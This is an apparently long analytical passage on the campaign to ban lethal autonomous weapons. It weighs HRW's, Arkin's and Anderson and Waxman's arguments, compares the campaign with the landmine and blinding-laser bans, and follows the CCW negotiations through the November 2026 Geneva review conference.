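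He proposed using robots only for narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the Korean demilitarized zone, preferably in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. Soldiers would stay on the battlefield, and people could override the machines.

HRW replied in a 2016 report that emotions also hold soldiers back. Many are deeply reluctant to kill, and troops may refuse an order to fire on their own people, whereas robots would not refuse. HRW also doubted that armies would keep to narrow missions. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a lawful strike on a lone target in an empty desert, but armies fired the weapons into populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Vardi, also sceptical, thought Arkin might be right technically, but that military designers would go on working mainly to make weapons deadlier.

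In 2014 Goose answered the claim that robots could be more ethical than soldiers by observing that most of the promised benefits are available from systems that people still control. If a robot's sensors can recognize a civilian, they can warn a soldier not to shoot. This reply fails only where there is no time to ask a person, or where the enemy has cut the communications link. Human Rights Watch returned to the claim in 2020, arguing that technical fixes were not enough because none of the nine UN meetings held since 2014 had spent much time on better programming as a solution. This is a poor argument, since the agenda of a diplomatic meeting is no evidence of what engineers can do.

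### Who would answer for a mistake

If a soldier murders a civilian, a court can punish the soldier. Goose argued that an autonomous weapon might leave nobody to punish. HRW calls this the accountability gap, and the 2016 report works through the candidates:

- The machine cannot commit a crime, because a crime requires a guilty state of mind, and punishing a machine would mean nothing.
- The commander did not order the particular attack. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about, but a malfunction is not a crime and they may have had no way to foresee it.
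- The programmer and the manufacturer escape criminal liability unless they intended the harm.
- Civil suits would usually fail, at least in the United States, where the law protects both the government and its weapons contractors.

A no-fault compensation fund would give victims money, but in HRW's view it would not establish blame or deter anyone.

Anderson and Waxman think this puts too much weight on criminal trials. The laws of war mostly work through states and armies, which plan operations, review weapons and set rules of engagement. They argue that it would be a mistake to give up a weapon that reduced harm just so that there was always somebody to prosecute. Programmers' choices might be easier to examine than a soldier's, because the code records them.

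The accountability gap is real for errors that nobody could foresee, but it does not obviously require a ban. HRW suggests that a treaty could hold anyone who used a banned weapon responsible for what it did. If governments can assign responsibility by treaty in that case, they could also make commanders answer for the autonomous weapons they deploy under rules short of a ban, though they may not want to.

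### Spread, and easier wars

Goose expected that if one country acquired fully autonomous weapons, others would feel they had to follow, and that autocrats and armed groups would get them too. Countries with less advanced industries could copy a captured system more easily than invent one. He also feared that leaders would go to war more readily if they were not risking their own soldiers' lives, while civilians would still be living where the robots fought.

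Anderson and Waxman find the last point morally backwards. They say that denying soldiers protection so that leaders will hesitate to fight amounts to holding the soldiers hostage. People also complained that drones and high-altitude bombing would make leaders less hesitant to fight, and making force easier to use can help stop an atrocity too. HRW answered that removing soldiers from the battlefield may shift the danger to civilians rather than eliminate it.

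The arms race is a harder problem for both sides. It gives every country a reason to want the others bound by a treaty. But Anderson and Waxman warn that the states most likely to build the weapons are the least likely to respect one, and that an unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to make than a lawful one. Careful armies might then need faster automated defences against careless ones.

### Waiting, a moratorium or a ban

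Goose thought it irresponsible to wait and see whether these predictions came true, because once the weapons had spread nobody could put "the genie back in the bottle". He relied on the precautionary principle. Its best-known form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Goose conceded that nobody could prove either that engineers would make the weapons safe or that they would fail, and he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to build them.

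This argument works only if a ban has few drawbacks. In its 2016 report, HRW judged the expense of negotiating and carrying out a treaty to be small. Arkin sees the main drawback as the loss of civilians whom better machines might have saved, and Anderson and Waxman add that a ban on research would hide this loss, since nobody would learn what the technology could have done. Goose also overstated how permanent the weapons would be, since dozens of governments have destroyed their mines and cluster munitions under treaties he worked on. A weaker version of his point still holds, because a country can leave a treaty more quickly than the world can disarm.

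Goose and Arkin were closer than their titles suggest. Arkin wanted a moratorium on development and deployment until researchers knew whether the weapons could spare civilians, and said he would accept a ban if they could not. In 2014 Goose had urged governments that were not ready for a ban to adopt national moratoria while they negotiated. Both men would have stopped deployment at that point. They disagreed about whether good test results should ever allow it to go ahead, and Goose thought they should not because of the moral objection to the weapons.

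As with mines, Goose preferred a complete ban to rules on use, which he thought armies would be tempted to break in the heat of battle. He also counted on stigma, although the record of the earlier bans only partly supports that hope.

Anderson and Waxman proposed relying on existing law instead. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state must check whether using a new weapon would break international law. They wanted the United States to apply such reviews strictly, explain its standards and let common norms develop along with the technology. They thought a treaty drafted too early would be out of date or too vague to matter.

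Anderson knew the other side of this argument well because he had once run HRW's arms programme. Rift Valley Institute's *Kenneth Anderson* calls him the programme's founding director. Carnegie Council's *Kenneth Anderson* dates his appointment to 1991, while Crimes of War gives his term as 1992 to 1994, which would mean he was in charge when Goose arrived. By 2013 he and Waxman regarded the landmine ban as "very much the exception rather than the rule".

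HRW objected in 2016 that fewer than 30 states were known to carry out weapons reviews, and that those states kept the results secret. It knew of no published case in which a review had stopped a weapon. Anderson and Waxman write that Pentagon lawyers did reject blinding lasers in the 1990s. But governments also banned those lasers by treaty, and Goose made that treaty his main precedent.

### The ban on blinding lasers

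The Vienna conference that deadlocked over mines in 1995 also adopted a CCW protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States and China had prototypes, but nobody had fielded the weapon. Goose worked on that ban too, and he cited it as proof that states could prohibit a weapon before it was fielded, and do so by consensus even though the United States had initially opposed the ban.

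Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memo to CCW delegates, explains why governments agreed to ban blinding lasers. The injury was horrifying and easy to picture, and the ICRC publicized it with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The lasers would have cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts at a 1991 ICRC meeting estimated that rich countries could keep them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Armies concluded they would be safer if nobody had the weapon. Governments also made sure the ban would not affect anything else they valued. The United States insisted on keeping lasers for aiming, measuring distance and disrupting enemy optics, and the protocol covers only lasers with blinding as one of their intended combat functions.

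HRW says that no country has since produced the lasers or used them in war, including countries outside the protocol. It suggests that stigma may have helped. The lasers may also have been easy to do without, since armies have many other ways to disable enemy soldiers.

The memo acknowledges that a blinding laser is one kind of device, while fully autonomous weapons are a broad class that could transform warfare. HRW argues that this makes a ban more urgent. That may be true, but it also means armies would have to give up more. In 1995 they gave up a minor weapon and kept every other use of the laser. A ban on autonomous weapons would require them to give up speed, and the ability to keep fighting when the enemy jams their communications, across aircraft, ships and ground forces. The legal objections also differ, because delegates condemned the laser for the wound it caused, and a robot's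 bullet causes the same wound as a soldier's.

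## Does the landmine method work for autonomous weapons?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013 with many of the people who had won the landmine ban, and it used most of the same methods. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns each took about five years to get a treaty. After more than thirteen years, the killer robots campaign has not yet persuaded governments to open formal treaty negotiations.

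### How Human Rights Watch came to lead the campaign

The idea came from outside the disarmament groups. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, began calling for international rules in 2007. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. According to Charli Carpenter, HRW and the International Committee of the Red Cross both declined to take up the issue at first because it sounded like science fiction.

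*'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) reconstructs what happened next, partly from an interview with Mary Wareham. The issue appeared in an internal HRW planning memo in October 2011, and staff passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". In March 2012 Article 36, a small group led by veterans of the cluster munition campaign, became the first non-governmental organization to call publicly for a ban. HRW began its own report soon afterwards. That autumn seven groups met in New York and agreed to form a coalition, and on 19 November HRW published *Losing Humanity*, which Goose edited and Jody Williams commented on at length. The campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013 with HRW as coordinator, and a friendly robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. Seven of the eight groups on the steering committee had worked closely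 on the landmine campaign or had leaders who had.

Carpenter argues in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* and in a book that a few powerful organizations decide which causes the others take up. In disarmament, these are HRW and the ICRC. She wrote on Duck of Minerva that a full report, unlike a press release, shows that an organization has committed thought and resources to an issue. HRW's report also separated autonomous weapons from drones. Earlier critics had tended to lump the two together.

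Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give a less flattering explanation. They think groups and individual campaigners were competing to claim a new issue as work on cluster munitions wound down, and chose a demand that suited their skills. Regulating autonomy would have meant technical arguments about programming, which ICRAC's members understood better than the campaigners did, whereas the campaigners knew how to get a weapon banned. "We don't do arms control," Wareham said. The dates fit this account, since HRW moved only after Article 36, a smaller group, had. But HRW had the issue on its list five months before Article 36 spoke up, and it is unclear from the order of events whether HRW hurried out of rivalry or conviction.

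### Goose's verdict on the talks

In November 2013 the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, only seven months after the campaign's launch. Progress then slowed. By October 2016 they had held three informal meetings of experts (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*), and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter warning of an arms race. A formal expert group followed, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

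Goose told Democracy Now! in December 2021, shortly before the CCW's five-yearly review conference, that most countries wanted a treaty, while the United States was proposing a non-binding code of conduct. He objected that a code "presupposes that indeed you will pursue these weapons" and leaves governments to argue only about how to regulate them. He thought the United States mainly wanted to protect its ability to produce the weapons. He named Russia, Israel, South Korea and India as the other problem countries.

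Goose had made much the same objection to the weak protocols on mines and cluster munitions. The objection has the same difficulty here, because a modest code might influence armies that would never sign a ban. But states that can ignore a code have little reason to hold back when a rival does not.

The conference did not open negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already named two alternatives, an independent process like the ones Canada and Norway had started or negotiations in the UN General Assembly. In November 2022 HRW and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic developed the idea in *An Agenda for Action*, a 40-page report. It proposed that governments begin a treaty process elsewhere, modeled on earlier humanitarian bans, according to the clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity*. Common Dreams (2022) quoted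 HRW's complaint that nearly a decade of discussion had produced "no tangible results".

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans each left the CCW after a single failed attempt, while the killer robots campaign stayed through two review conferences. The article attributes the delay partly to the pandemic. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen pointed out in 2019 that the campaign also had no government in the role that Canada and Norway had played in the earlier campaigns.

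Leaving would also achieve less this time. The mine treaty did a great deal of good without the United States, Russia or China because many of the worst minefields were in countries that joined. But only a few countries are leading the development of autonomous weapons. A treaty without them would mostly bind states with nothing to give up, and would depend on stigma to influence those that stayed out.

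Governments did take the issue to the General Assembly, but only to supplement the CCW talks. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* describes a December 2024 resolution that set up informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Delegates there discussed ethics, human rights and security risks, which the Geneva talks had largely set aside to focus on the laws of war. In 2025 a General Assembly committee sent the matter back to Geneva, asking the CCW's members to complete their draft.

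### What the experts agreed in September 2026

That draft came from a 2023 mandate, in which the members told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore write the contents of a treaty without deciding whether there would be one. The Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate based on that text. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

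The chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

Human Rights Watch (2026) listed what Russia, the United States and others had removed from the report. It no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international law. Without the references to ethics, the final text no longer covers Goose's moral objection. Removing traceability also makes his worry about accountability harder to answer, because investigators need a record of what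 a machine did before they can blame anyone for it.

### Where the comparison with landmines fails

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, pointed out that anyone who opposes the weapons because they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers has to accept them once engineers solve that problem. In 2021 the two political scientists published a longer comparison of the killer robots campaign with the campaigns against mines and blinding lasers. They concluded that the killer robots campaign was unlikely to succeed because it had followed the earlier ones too closely. Sauer nevertheless supports the cause. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he argues for a binding duty to keep meaningful human control, and he belongs to ICRAC, which co-founded the campaign.

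Autonomous weapons are hard to stigmatize because they have no typical appearance and cause no typical wound. A campaigner can put a mine on a table in front of a diplomat, but autonomy is something that many different weapons can have, to varying degrees and perhaps only some of the time. An autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a pilot controls remotely. The phrase "killer robots" gets attention, but it also sounds like science fiction, and opponents have used that to call the talks premature.

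The lack of victims was less of an obstacle than it might seem, since nobody had fielded blinding lasers either. But campaigners against lasers could point to blindness as a distinctive injury.

Armies also have more to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons than from a ban on landmines. Campaigners could argue that mines rarely affected how a war ended, but the military advantages of autonomy are likely to grow.

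Monitoring has a similar problem. Researchers can identify a cluster munition from its fragments, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or the software picked the target. Investigators would need the weapon's records or someone who was there. Automated Decision Research tracks governments' positions and weapons systems for the campaign, but it would find it much harder to prove that an army had broken a rule on human control.

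The landmine campaign's coalition-building was easier to repeat. Rosert and Sauer counted 160 member organizations in 66 countries in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by May 2020, and reported that governments almost unanimously credited the campaign with bringing the issue to the UN.

They recommended that campaigners make three changes. The first was to base their case on human dignity, an argument that would still apply if the machines became accurate. The second was to ask for a positive duty of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. The third was to stay in the CCW but challenge its consensus rule and press for a majority vote. Goose had stressed the moral argument for years, so the first would have changed his emphasis only a little. The third is the least convincing, since it is hard to see why Russia or the United States would allow a vote they expected to lose.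 HRW's 2022 proposal instead favoured moving to a forum where no country has a veto.

Campaigners still defend the method. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on the views of campaign groups, suggests new messages, partners and tactics while keeping the principles. It does not respond directly to Rosert and Sauer. In practice, the campaign has moved towards their second recommendation.

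### From a complete ban to prohibitions and restrictions

The campaign originally wanted a preemptive ban on the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* puts it. The change began while Goose still ran the arms division. In the 2021 interview, he said most countries wanted a treaty with "prohibitions and regulations".

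A treaty of this kind bans some weapons outright and allows others under conditions, such as limits on where and for how long an army may use them. It would presumably ban a machine that hunts people through a town, and restrict but allow a Patriot battery that shoots down missiles. This makes the definition of an autonomous weapon less of a problem. Under a complete ban, calling the Patriot autonomous would have outlawed it, so every army with such a defence had a reason to fight over the wording.

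The drawback is that negotiators could loosen the limits on time and area, as Goose had watched them do with the failure rate for self-destructing mines. The conditions would also have to cover weapons as different as ship defences and small drones.

### Is a ban still preemptive?

Goose told Democracy Now! in 2021 that weapons with no human in the loop "do not yet exist". By June 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross was calling them "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and describing their development and use as widespread. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, also says countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own.

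The Associated Press is more cautious. Activists told it that armies had used drones able to strike independently in a few cases, but it found no widespread rollout, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Part of the difference comes from how people define autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, which includes decades-old air defences. Some campaigners also mention AI that suggests targets to a human officer. Such AI may be dangerous, especially if the officer approves every suggestion, but it is not a fully autonomous weapon by Goose's definition.

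It is therefore too late to ban autonomous weapons as early as blinding lasers were banned. A treaty could still come before they are used on a large scale, or before they routinely hunt people in cities. Their use in war might give the campaign the evidence it lacked at the start, if investigators can establish which deaths resulted from a machine selecting the target.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

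The CCW's seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, UN secretary-general António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called for states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference at least start negotiations. In a statement on 18 November, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

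Much of the bargaining took place in private. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegates had put brackets around all its main provisions to mark the wording as disputed.

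The conference ran past its Friday deadline, and supporters of a treaty gave way step by step. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly told others that Moscow had not authorized him to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

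On 21 November the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding. Because they must agree by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

The United States also opposed a specific mandate for a binding treaty, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The press accounts cover Russia's objections in the final hours in more detail, so it is hard to tell whether the United States would have held out alone. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) singled out Russia among the countries dragging their feet.

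Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can merely regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). His foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward", but Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Verity Coyle, speaking for HRW, called the outcome "disappointing".

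The Swiss view has some merit, because the old mandate covered only elements and the new one covers an instrument. But governments first took up the subject in 2013 and still have not agreed to negotiate.

### How many states want a treaty?

Supporters cite several numbers that measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that year's committee vote. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published its latest count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

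| States | When | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | December 2024 | A General Assembly resolution setting up informal consultations |
| 156 | 2025 | A committee resolution asking the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation" |
| Over 70 | September 2026 | Using the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations |
| 98 | November 2026 | A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count |

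The General Assembly figures are the largest because those resolutions were the least demanding. A government can vote for consultations and still oppose a treaty. The figure of 98 is the best measure of support for binding rules. It comes from the campaign, but Swissinfo independently put the number at nearly 100.

The CCW has 128 members. If all 98 states belong to it, they make up more than three quarters of the membership, enough to win a vote under the two-thirds rule used in the Oslo landmine negotiations.

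Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. Austria, Belgium and Mexico, three of the seven countries behind the proposal for negotiations, were also in the core group that produced the Mine Ban Treaty. They could host a conference without Russia's permission, but the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.
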